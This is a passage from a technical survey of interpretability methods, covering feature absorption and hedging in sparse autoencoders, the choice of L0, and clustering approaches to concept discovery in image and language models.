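The L1 penalty also led dictionaries to drop the general "animal" latent in favour of latents for whole dogs and whole cats. Here the general latent remains but fails to activate on one word that starts with S. This failure is harder to notice, because someone who looked through the texts that activate the latent would see only words starting with S and no sign of the missing one.

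Chanin and colleagues got the predicted result in small SAEs with four latents, trained on data with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latents for that pair showed absorption and the other two stayed correct. Partial absorption was common in less tidy data. If the general feature varied in strength, the general latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1, supplying what the specific latent didn't. Partial absorption also occurred when the hierarchy wasn't strict. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features and at 1 on inputs with the general feature alone.

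Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. It also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents, on data with 12 features. The feature frequencies in that experiment imply an average of 2.14 features per input, slightly more than the SAE could activate. Absorbing the one hierarchical pair reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit of two.

### First letters of words

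To measure absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept for which every correct case is known, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed several words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and recorded the activations on that word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe to recognise words that start with it. They then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

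No dictionary did as well as the probes. In one with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the main latent for words starting with S fired on most of them but not on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired there instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

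To check that Gemma used this component, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from that latent and repeated the test, the effect nearly vanished, so the latent for the word was carrying the information about its first letter.

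They turned this case into a measure that can run on many dictionaries:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There may be more than one, because of ordinary splitting. In one dictionary "starts with L" had a latent for capital L and another for lowercase. A further latent counts as a main latent if it raises the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is off.
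3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer for these words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including SAEs trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B (both 2024). Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the absorption rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per input. The rate showed no clear pattern across layers.

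These rates are probably too low. A word doesn't count as a case of absorption if a main latent still fires weakly, as in partial absorption, or if several latents together absorb the letter information. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it will answer, so changing latents on the word itself has little effect.

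Wider dictionaries absorb more because they have latents for more individual words, and a dictionary can only absorb "short" if it has a latent for "short". Another experiment by Chanin and colleagues is consistent with this. They tried to change the letter Gemma gave by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. This worked better with latents from the smaller dictionaries, though even then it worked completely for some words and not at all for others.

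Two dictionary sizes are not enough to tell whether absorption keeps growing. Peng and colleagues saw a decline in latents for words starting with "a", but it reversed in still larger dictionaries. The 2024 result could come from sizes before a similar reversal. It could also mean that Gemma Scope's larger dictionaries had too few active latents for their size.

### Feature hedging

A narrow dictionary has no latent to spare for "short", so it can't absorb anything into one, but it runs into a different problem. Take a dictionary with one latent and two perpendicular features, and let the specific feature be present on a fifth of the inputs that contain the general one and on no others. The latent could represent only the general feature. When the specific feature is present, the reconstruction then misses it entirely, with a squared error of 1, so the average error over inputs with the general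 feature is 0.20. Now let the latent always add an amount $c$ of the specific direction as well. The average error is

$$0.2\,(1-c)^2 + 0.8\,c^2$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.2$, where it equals 0.16. The latent is slightly wrong on every input instead of badly wrong on a fifth of them, and squared error favours that.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE on this case, and its one latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one. This ratio is slightly above 0.2 because the encoder also mixes the features, so the latent fires more strongly when the specific feature is present and adds more of the specific direction when it is needed. If the encoder and decoder share a direction, the best ratio is 0.24, with an error of about 0.153.

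A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because the specific feature never occurs alone and the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as a pure one would. Nor does hedging require a hierarchy. The researchers varied how often the second feature occurred with and without the first:

| Relation | Second feature, first present | Second feature, first absent | What the latent learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
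| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both correlated features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. A second latent doesn't help in the same way with the hierarchy, because two latents are enough for absorption. When the dictionary has one latent, the general latent picks up some of the specific feature, and when the dictionary has two, the general latent doesn't fire when the specific feature is present.

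The two errors differ in several other respects:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for the second feature |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy, at least approximately | Any correlation |
| Change to the general latent's encoder | Subtracts the specific feature | Adds the specific feature |
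| Change to its decoder | None | Adds the specific feature |

The difference in the decoder gave the researchers a way to measure hedging in language models. If a latent has mixed in a feature that lacks its own latent, it should lose that part when the feature gets one. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made two copies. They added 64 latents to one copy and trained both on another 250 million tokens. For each original latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies. The hedging degree of a dictionary with $m$ latents is

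$$h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of $\delta_i$ that lies in the space of the 64 new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{random}}$ does the same for 64 random ones. The random directions correct for changes that would overlap with the new latents by chance.

On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree fell as dictionaries grew from 128 latents to 65,536, but it never reached zero. It was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones. In the one case the researchers examined closely, they added a latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent came to respond to links to CSS files in web pages. The original latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for these and other links.

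The fall in hedging with dictionary size may come partly from the measure, which averages over all the original latents while the number of new ones stays at 64. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50% but one of 65,536 by only about 0.1%, and most latents in the larger dictionary are unrelated to the new ones. The measure would also count a broad latent as hedging if it narrowed because it had split. The small SAEs give cleaner evidence for the direction of the effect, since adding the missing latent to them removed the mixing completely.

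### Remedies

Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the right mixture of the two errors should cancel out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso try to find this mixture by adjusting Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside a larger one. The nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, so they give the small dictionaries less weight in the loss.

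A weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result when there was one general feature and three equally common specific ones. No single weight worked for all three when they were present on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the general feature's inputs. At the best weight, 0.17, the general latent still mixed in some of the most common specific feature and partly failed to fire on inputs with the rarest. Real concepts vary in frequency far more than this, so *Feature Hedging* suggests learning a separate weight for each latent. On Gemma 2 2B, intermediate weights did better than either extreme on several tests, but not all.

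Other remedies change the penalty. *C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to ordinary sparsity penalties, which treat each input separately and so don't encourage the SAE to represent the same concept with the same latent on "short" and on "small". It adds a term, based on decoder directions and batch statistics, that rewards consistent choices, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) breaks up co-occurrence patterns in the training text, and reports less absorption on Gemma 2 2B and the older Pythia-160M (2023). A lower absorption rate isn't enough to show that general latents have become correct, though. A dictionary of 128 latents would also have little absorption, because it has few specific latents to absorb anything.

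### L0 as a second control on granularity

Lowering L0, the number of latents active per input, makes latents narrower even at a fixed dictionary size, much as enlarging the dictionary does. In the first-letter experiment, the latent for a letter seldom fired on words that didn't start with that letter when L0 was low, but it missed many that did. Letters also split across several latents more often. At high L0, the latent caught most of the words it should have, along with many it shouldn't have.

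The F1 score of the letter latents was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier half of the model and 50 to 100 in the later half. These are averages, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so one L0 can't suit every concept.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the number of features present on an average input, although researchers usually choose it by trading simplicity against accuracy. The paper tested this on synthetic data with five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When another SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the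 feature they were all correlated with, but none of one another. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up a negative amount of it instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly come to contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature, because the two topics rarely occur together.

This resembles hedging, but the dictionary had a latent for every feature and too few of them could be active at once. That difference may explain why the hedging degree on Gemma changed only slightly with L0. This degree measures what existing latents lose when new ones are added, and adding latents would not undo mixing among features that already have their own.

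A larger test had 50 features, with an average of 11 present. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the correct latents. At 18 it learned some mixed latents and many correct ones, and at 5 every latent was wrong to some degree, especially those for common features. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary made of the true features and held to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

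Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and many comparisons between dictionary sizes use the same measure. If L0 is below the correct value, this measure can favour whichever dictionary mixes its features more effectively. So when a larger dictionary has lower error, it does reconstruct activations better, but this is not good evidence that its latents are more accurate.

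Starting with L0 too low is also harder to correct than starting with it too high. An SAE that began at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 still learned the true features, but one that began at 2 kept many wrong latents after moving gradually to 11.

Nobody knows how many features are present in a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. Latents that have mixed in the same features become more similar to each other. The measure is therefore the average similarity, ignoring sign, over all pairs of decoder directions:

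$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

On the data with 50 features, this measure was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. On Gemma 2 2B, individual latents detected labelled concepts best at the L0 chosen this way. The researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

The measure is less certain on a language model than on the synthetic data, where the true features were perpendicular, so any similarity between latents was a mistake. If a language model stores related features in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture, a correct dictionary would have some similar latents too. The measure's agreement with detection performance is reassuring, but it comes from a single model.

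The correct L0 probably also depends on dictionary size. A small dictionary has no latents for rare features, so fewer of the features on each input can have an active latent. Many of the experiments on feature splitting compared sizes at one fixed L0, so the larger dictionaries may have had a greater shortage of active latents than the smaller ones. That shortage could have caused some of the splitting and absorption attributed to size.

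### Why an optimal dictionary breaks up a hierarchy

The toy calculations compare a few solutions chosen by hand. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet in an idealised problem. This problem has an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1 and no encoder, so the strengths for each input can take any non-negative values.

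For two latents, the condition concerns the angle $\theta$ between their decoder directions and how one behaves while the other is off. Let $z$ be the strength of the specific latent and $\bar z$ its average over all inputs, and suppose that it is sometimes zero. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that

$$\frac{z - \bar z}{\bar z}$$

takes on inputs where the general latent is off.

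In the opening example, the general latent is on for 20 per cent of inputs, and the specific one is on for 5 per cent, all of them within that 20 per cent. Whenever a faithful general latent is off, the specific one is off too, so the expression is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. Because the two features have different directions, a dictionary with faithful latents for both can't be optimal.

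With absorption, however, the general latent is also off on the 5 per cent of inputs where the specific one fires, and on those inputs the expression equals $0.95/0.05 = 19$. The permitted range runs from −1 to 19, which includes every possible value of $-\cos\theta$. The condition also holds with the two latents swapped, so the pair is stable.

Splitting is another way to satisfy the condition. If every breed of dog has its own latent and none represents dogs in general, no latent is contained in another. Dorrell describes absorption as a version of splitting in which one category is a remainder, such as "dogs of any breed without its own latent". On this view, the remainder should shrink as the dictionary grows, which fits the higher absorption rates that Chanin and colleagues found in the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries.

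A related condition determines whether a feature missing from the dictionary distorts the existing latents. If "labrador" has no latent and never occurs without "dog", an optimal "dog" latent must include part of the labrador direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular. This is the same hedging effect, derived from a more general argument. A missing feature that varies freely while the existing latents are off need not distort them.

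Dorrell tested the condition for latents on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 sufficiently active latents. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but he found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Those violations tended to be hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words, which is narrow in English text, fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

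Finding no violations among 14 million pairs on the training data is weaker evidence than it seems. The condition depends on the range of values, not on how often they occur, so a single input on which the specific latent fires without the general one can be enough to satisfy it. A nearly perfect hierarchy could therefore pass the test, though the violations on other texts show that the test can fail.

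Both routes break up the general concept in favour of specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, describe a case where the opposite is cheaper. They charge a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its strength, and suppose that $k$ specific features from one family are present at once. Each consists of a shared direction of length 1 and a separate part of length $\alpha$. Using $k$ specific latents costs $k\lambda$ and reconstructs everything. One general latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the separate parts it leaves out. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

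$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three features present and $\alpha = 0.5$, the general latent replaces the specific ones at any sparsity penalty above 0.375. With only one present, it never does. Zhang and colleagues call this "absorption" too, although here the specific latents disappear and the general one stays whole. Their case requires several specific features at once, so it doesn't arise in the spelling experiment, where each input is a single word with one first letter. It could arise for a text that mentions several kinds of fruit. Their threshold matched the results on synthetic data well, but the evidence from a language model, Pythia-160M, is mostly correlational.

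Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops. The idealised problem with unlimited latents has an optimal solution in which each input activates at most one latent. Two inputs can share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias, $b_{\text{dec}}$. If the bias is zero, blue squares with different proportions of blue and square therefore get separate latents. The number of latents at which splitting ends depends on the number of distinct directions in the data, not the number of concepts.

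Once every input's reconstruction is within a distance $\lambda$ of the original, adding another latent cannot lower the loss. With a stronger penalty, this point is reached with fewer latents. This agrees with the effect of the penalty on feature counts in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

Dorrell states limits to the theory. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being optimal. They concern the idealised problem, not any particular encoder, and the tests covered only pairs and small sets of latents. The proof does not cover TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, although Chanin and colleagues found absorption in both. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that such SAEs might keep a hierarchy intact if the limit on active latents is high enough.

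## Clustering activations and the effect of the cluster count

Clustering assigns each activation to a single cluster, whereas a general and a specific SAE latent can both fire on the same word unless absorption prevents it. The word "short" can therefore be in a broad cluster of words that start with S or in a narrower one, but not in both. The cluster count $K$ largely determines how narrow its cluster is.

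### K in three algorithms

In every round, k-means compares each activation with each centroid, so the running time grows in proportion to $K$. It needs little memory beyond the activations and centroids. The result depends on the starting point, so *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) ran k-means from 10 starting points each time.

A new value of $K$ requires a new run, and the new clusters need not be subdivisions of the old ones. For points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 6, the best boundary with $K = 2$ is at 3. With $K = 3$, the best boundaries are at 2 and 4, so the middle cluster contains points from both of the earlier clusters.

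Agglomerative clustering works from the bottom up. Each activation starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the closest pair until only one cluster is left. Under the usual rule, Ward's criterion, the closest pair is the one whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between activations and their cluster means. Merging clusters $A$ and $B$ adds

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|_2^2$$

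where $|A|$ is the number of activations in $A$ and $\mu_A$ is their mean. Merging two clusters of 100 activations whose means are a distance of 1 apart adds 50. Merging a single activation into a cluster of 100 at a distance of 5 adds only about 25, so the algorithm does that first.

The mergers form a tree, so one run gives the clusters for every $K$. Going from $K$ to $K+1$ splits exactly one cluster in two. The user can instead cut the tree at a chosen height, which sets the maximum distance at which two clusters can merge. The number of clusters then depends on the data. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) uses such a threshold to group occurrences of words by meaning.

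Keeping the clusters nested can raise the error. On the line from 0 to 6, a tree that has the two halves at $K = 2$ must split one of them at $K = 3$. The average squared error is then about 0.47, compared with 0.33 for three equal parts. Memory is a bigger problem, because the algorithm stores the distance between every pair of activations. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) puts the requirement at about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 activations.

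A Gaussian mixture treats the activations as samples from $K$ bell-shaped distributions:

$$p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the share of activations that come from component $i$, $\mu_i$ is the component's centre, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes its width in every direction. As in k-means, fitting alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each activation came from each component, and the second re-estimates the components from the activations, weighted by those probabilities. Each activation gets $K$ probabilities instead of one label, and the clusters can be long and thin or differ in size.

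This flexibility requires a lot of data in high dimensions. For activations of 768 numbers, each covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries. Dividing 210,000 activations among 1,000 components leaves about 210 for each. These can vary in at most 209 directions, so the estimated width is zero in all the others and the fit breaks down. This is usually fixed by restricting the covariances, for example to a single width for each component. If all components have the same width in every direction and that width shrinks to zero, the mixture becomes k-means.

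The probabilities also become much less useful. With components of width 1 and equal shares, an activation typically lies at a squared distance of about 768 from its centre. If the squared distance to another centre is only 20 greater, a difference of less than 3 per cent, the first component is about 22,000 times as probable. Almost every activation therefore belongs to one component with near certainty, even when another centre is nearly as close.

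All three algorithms depend on distances, which become less informative as dimensions are added. If the numbers in an activation were independent and normally distributed, the squared distance between two random activations would have a standard deviation equal to its mean in two dimensions, but only 5 per cent of its mean in 768. The effect is weaker in real activations because their numbers are correlated. It depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, which can be much smaller than the length of the vector.

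### Why continuous data have no natural K

If activations form separate groups, the clustering error shows how many there are. Suppose the data lie on a line in three equal groups of width 1, centred at 0, 10 and 20. The lowest average squared error is about 66.8 with one cluster, 16.8 with two, 0.083 with three and 0.063 with four. The error falls steeply up to three clusters and very little after that.

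A continuum has no such point. Let activations fill a $d$-dimensional cube of side $L$ evenly, and divide it into $K$ smaller cubes, each with a centroid in the middle. Each small cube has side $L K^{-1/d}$, and the average squared distance from a point in it to its centre is

$$\frac{d}{12}\,L^2\,K^{-2/d}$$

Better-shaped cells lower the constant slightly but leave the exponent unchanged. For large $K$, the same exponent holds for any smooth spread of data over $d$ dimensions. Each doubling of $K$ therefore removes the same share of the error, and that share is small when $d$ is large:

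| Dimensions of the continuum | Error left after doubling $K$ | Increase in $K$ that halves the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 | 87% | 32 times |
| 50 | 97% | 34 million times |

Researchers often look for an elbow, a value of $K$ beyond which the error curve flattens. But a curve can appear to have an elbow even when there is no natural $K$. In two dimensions, for example, the error is proportional to $1/K$. Plotted from $K = 1$ to 10, this curve bends most visibly near 3. Plotted from 10 to 100, it has the same shape but bends near 32. The position of the elbow therefore depends on the range of $K$ plotted.

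The exponent also determines how k-means divides its centroids between common and rare kinds of activation. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, a feature present on a share $p$ of inputs gets latents in proportion to $p^{1/(1+\beta)}$ if its loss falls as the number of latents to the power $-\beta$. For k-means on a continuum, $\beta$ is $2/d$, so the number of centroids is proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$. If $d = 10$ and one region contains 100 times as many activations as another of the same volume, it gets about 46 times as many centroids, so each of its clusters has only about 2.2 times as many members. With $d = 50$, each has about 1.2 times as many. In high dimensions, k-means therefore tends to produce clusters with similar numbers of members, even when the data are very uneven.

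This tendency can be a problem for language because word frequencies are very uneven. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) studies how to discover words in unlabelled speech, where each cluster should ideally contain every occurrence of one word. Across three languages, agglomerative clustering and a method based on a graph of similar segments recovered the vocabulary better than k-means or a Gaussian mixture. In one test with 7,776 clusters, agglomerative clustering had a combined score of 33.1, against 17.2 for k-means. Its advantage relative to the k-means score was at least as large with 2,522 and 5,000 clusters, so the gap was not due to one badly chosen $K$. However, agglomerative clustering and the graph-based method both scale poorly to large datasets.

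### Image concepts

An early and influential use of clustering was Automated Concept-based Explanation, or ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, developed to find the visual concepts behind an image classifier's decisions. They applied it to 100 classes recognised by the network Inception-V3. For each class, ACE works as follows:

1. Cut 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. The aim is to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects.
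2. Resize each segment to the size of a full image, pass it through the network and record the activation at a late layer.
3. Cluster the activations with k-means and discard segments that are far from their centroid.
4. Score each cluster by how often a small shift of an image's activation towards the concept raises the network's score for the class.

For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant. For basketball, players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

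Granularity in ACE depends on the segment sizes, which limit what can be a concept, and on the number of clusters $K$, which determines how finely the segments are divided. Segmenting at three resolutions gives about 7,250 segments per class to divide among the $K$ clusters. The paper gives reasons for the resolutions and the choice of layer but treats $K$ as an implementation detail. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 clusters per class by default and lets the user change the number.

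Discarding distant segments partly makes up for a small $K$. Otherwise, every segment would have to belong to some concept, and segments that fit none of them well would make the clusters less coherent. But this step also removes rare concepts. If grass appears in only one image of a police van, there are too few grass segments to form a cluster, and ACE drops them. Ghorbani and colleagues intend this because they consider such a concept to have little to do with the class.

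Given six image segments, participants picked out the one from a different concept in 99 per cent of cases for ACE's clusters, compared with 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. This supports the coherence of ACE's clusters, but the test would not reveal a $K$ that was too large. If two clusters both contained wheels, each would look coherent, and the duplication would lower the score only if a question used segments from both.

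The classifier also relied on the clusters. The five most important concepts alone recovered about 80 per cent of its original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. This suggests that a short list of concepts can cover most of what the network uses for a class, at least when the list is ranked by importance.

Splitting a single neuron's activations into more clusters can greatly reduce the squared error while revealing almost no new concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses k-means to divide a neuron's activation strengths into ranges, then searches for a description of the image regions in each range. It uses five clusters, because with more of them the same descriptions were mostly repeated and matched the regions less well on average. Doubling $K$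 would still cut the squared error by about three-quarters if the strengths, which lie on a line, were spread smoothly.

### Words in context

Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative clustering to find what Google's language model BERT (2018) had learned, without deciding in advance which linguistic categories to look for. They ran news text through the model and clustered the activations of individual words. Because of memory limits, they reduced about 5 million tokens to 210,000 by removing function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than 10 times. This also removed much of the difference in frequency between words.

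The researchers set the number of clusters, $K$, to 1,000 for each layer. Smaller values gave too many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens, and larger values gave too many with fewer than five different words. They also tried two standard statistics for choosing $K$, the elbow and the silhouette, but neither gave reliable results. The choice of 1,000 is therefore a judgement about convenient cluster sizes, and depends on how much text there is to cluster.

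Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and found 243 (87 per cent) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its sibling in the tree contained decimal numbers used for amounts of money, so a slightly smaller $K$ could have produced a single cluster of decimal numbers. The annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters (76 per cent) would also be meaningful if merged with their sibling.

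The tree had meaningful groups at more than one level, which is evidence against a single correct $K$. If 1,000 clusters had matched BERT's concepts and merging had mixed unrelated ones, most of the merged clusters should have been meaningless. However, the annotators were judging whether people could name a group, and people can often name a broader category, so their judgements don't show which level BERT uses in its computation.

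Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a part of speech if at least 90 per cent of its tokens had the same tag. About 30 per cent of the clusters matched a detailed tag, and about 50 per cent matched after they merged the tags into nine broad ones. How well the clusters appear to fit therefore depends on how detailed the labels are, as well as on $K$.

Hawasly and colleagues tested whether k-means could replace agglomerative clustering and handle more text. They used $K = 600$, because the earlier work had found values from 600 to 1,000 satisfactory. To compare the algorithms, they took versions of BERT that had received extra training on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, which brings the activations closer to the labels. A cluster counted as aligned if at least 95 per cent of its words belonged to one tag. Coverage was the share of tags matched by at least one cluster. In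 the last layer, the results for parts of speech were:

| Algorithm | Words clustered | Aligned clusters | Tags covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

On average over the last three layers, k-means needed about 14 gigabytes of memory and 9 hours to cluster the full dataset. Agglomerative clustering needed 450 gigabytes and nearly 14 hours for about a quarter as many words. When both methods used the same words, k-means produced more aligned clusters than agglomerative clustering but covered no more tags.

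With $K$ fixed at 600, running k-means on all the data raised the average cluster size from about 400 words to about 1,500, yet alignment still improved. Narrower clusters are usually easier to match to a single tag, so the improvement probably came from the better sample of language. More data also helped on Meta's much larger Llama-2-7B (2023). In one layer, k-means covered 56 per cent of tags on the full data and 29 per cent when the researchers halved the data by leaving out very rare and very common words.

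K-means did better than agglomerative clustering here but worse on speech, probably because splitting a category among several clusters counts as an error only in the speech test. Here there are 600 clusters and only a few dozen parts of speech, so several clusters can contain nouns without lowering the alignment score. In the speech test, a common word should have one cluster. If k-means divides the word among several clusters of similar size, none of them contains all its occurrences.

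Later work has used much the same procedure with other values of $K$. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the agglomerative clusters to explain individual predictions. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) includes this method as a baseline with 400 clusters, less than half as many as in the original work on BERT. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes a learned list of concept vectors as a more scalable alternative, and tests it on models including Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B (2024). The results of both this alternative and k-means depend on the starting point, so the experiments use three random seeds for each.

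### Networks trained to use discrete codes

Clustering usually looks for groups in a network's activations without changing the network. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) changed the network to make its activations discrete. They inserted a codebook, a list of $C$ learned vectors called codes, at several places in a network. On each input, the codebook selects the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation and passes on their sum. The researchers then continued training the network and the codes together, mainly to predict the next token.

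With $k = 1$, the codebook works much like k-means, with $C$ in the role of $K$ and cosine similarity instead of distance. Only the identity of the selected codes passes on, not how strongly each one matches. The codebook can therefore transmit at most

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

bits for each token. With 10,000 codes, their usual size, this is about 14 bits for one active code, 91 for eight and 804 for 100. An ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each has 16,384. Doubling the codebook adds only one bit for each active code, so selecting more codes at once increases capacity much faster than lengthening the list.

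The researchers tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could be followed by 10 others. They trained small networks to continue the sequences and measured how often the networks produced a permitted transition. The codebooks were in the attention layers and in most cases also in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately:

| Location of codebooks | Codes in each | Active codes | Permitted transitions |
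| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention | 2,000 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 10,000 | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 2,000 | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 20,000 | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 20,000 | 128 | 95.8% |

With codebooks in both kinds of layer, four active codes out of 2,000 worked better than one out of 10,000. This agrees with their capacities, about 40 bits for the first setup and 14 bits for the second.

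In the network with 10,000 codes per codebook and one active at a time, most codes went unused, and the number of live codes per codebook ranged from 11 to 3,071. The codebook with 11 live codes was in the first feed-forward layer, where codes fire on individual tokens, and the inputs consist of the ten digits. Its live count therefore seems to reflect the number of different tokens to distinguish rather than the size of the codebook. Yet networks that started with fewer codes were less accurate, so the codes that ended up unused apparently helped during training.

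The codes matched the machine's states well. They detected single states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neurons at the same recall. When the researchers replaced the active codes in the feed-forward layers with codes for another state, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for that state. In later layers, several states often shared a code, usually states with similar next-token predictions. A codebook trained for prediction can therefore merge states that no longer need to be separate.

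These results describe the retrained network, not the original one. When the researchers froze the network and trained the codes only to reproduce its activations, the share of permitted transitions fell from 96.4 to 43.4 per cent. In a language model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text, codebooks with eight active codes in the attention layers lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Clustering a frozen network's activations also loses information, but the network can still use what the clusters leave out.

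### Reasoning steps in a very small dictionary

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used SAEs with 5 to 50 latents, rather than millions, as a clustering method. They wanted a short list of the steps in the reasoning that thinking models write out before they answer. The nine models they studied had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Four had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, four by imitating the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and one by both reinforcement learning and imitation.

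The models answered 12,102 questions from a test covering many academic subjects, producing about 430,000 sentences of reasoning. The token activations were averaged within each sentence, since a sentence usually contains one to three reasoning steps, and TopK SAEs with three active latents were trained on the averages. With 15 latents, the average latent is active on one sentence in five. An SAE this small has far fewer latents than the activations have dimensions, so it can represent only a few broad directions of variation. Each latent defines a category, and a sentence belongs to the category of its strongest latent.

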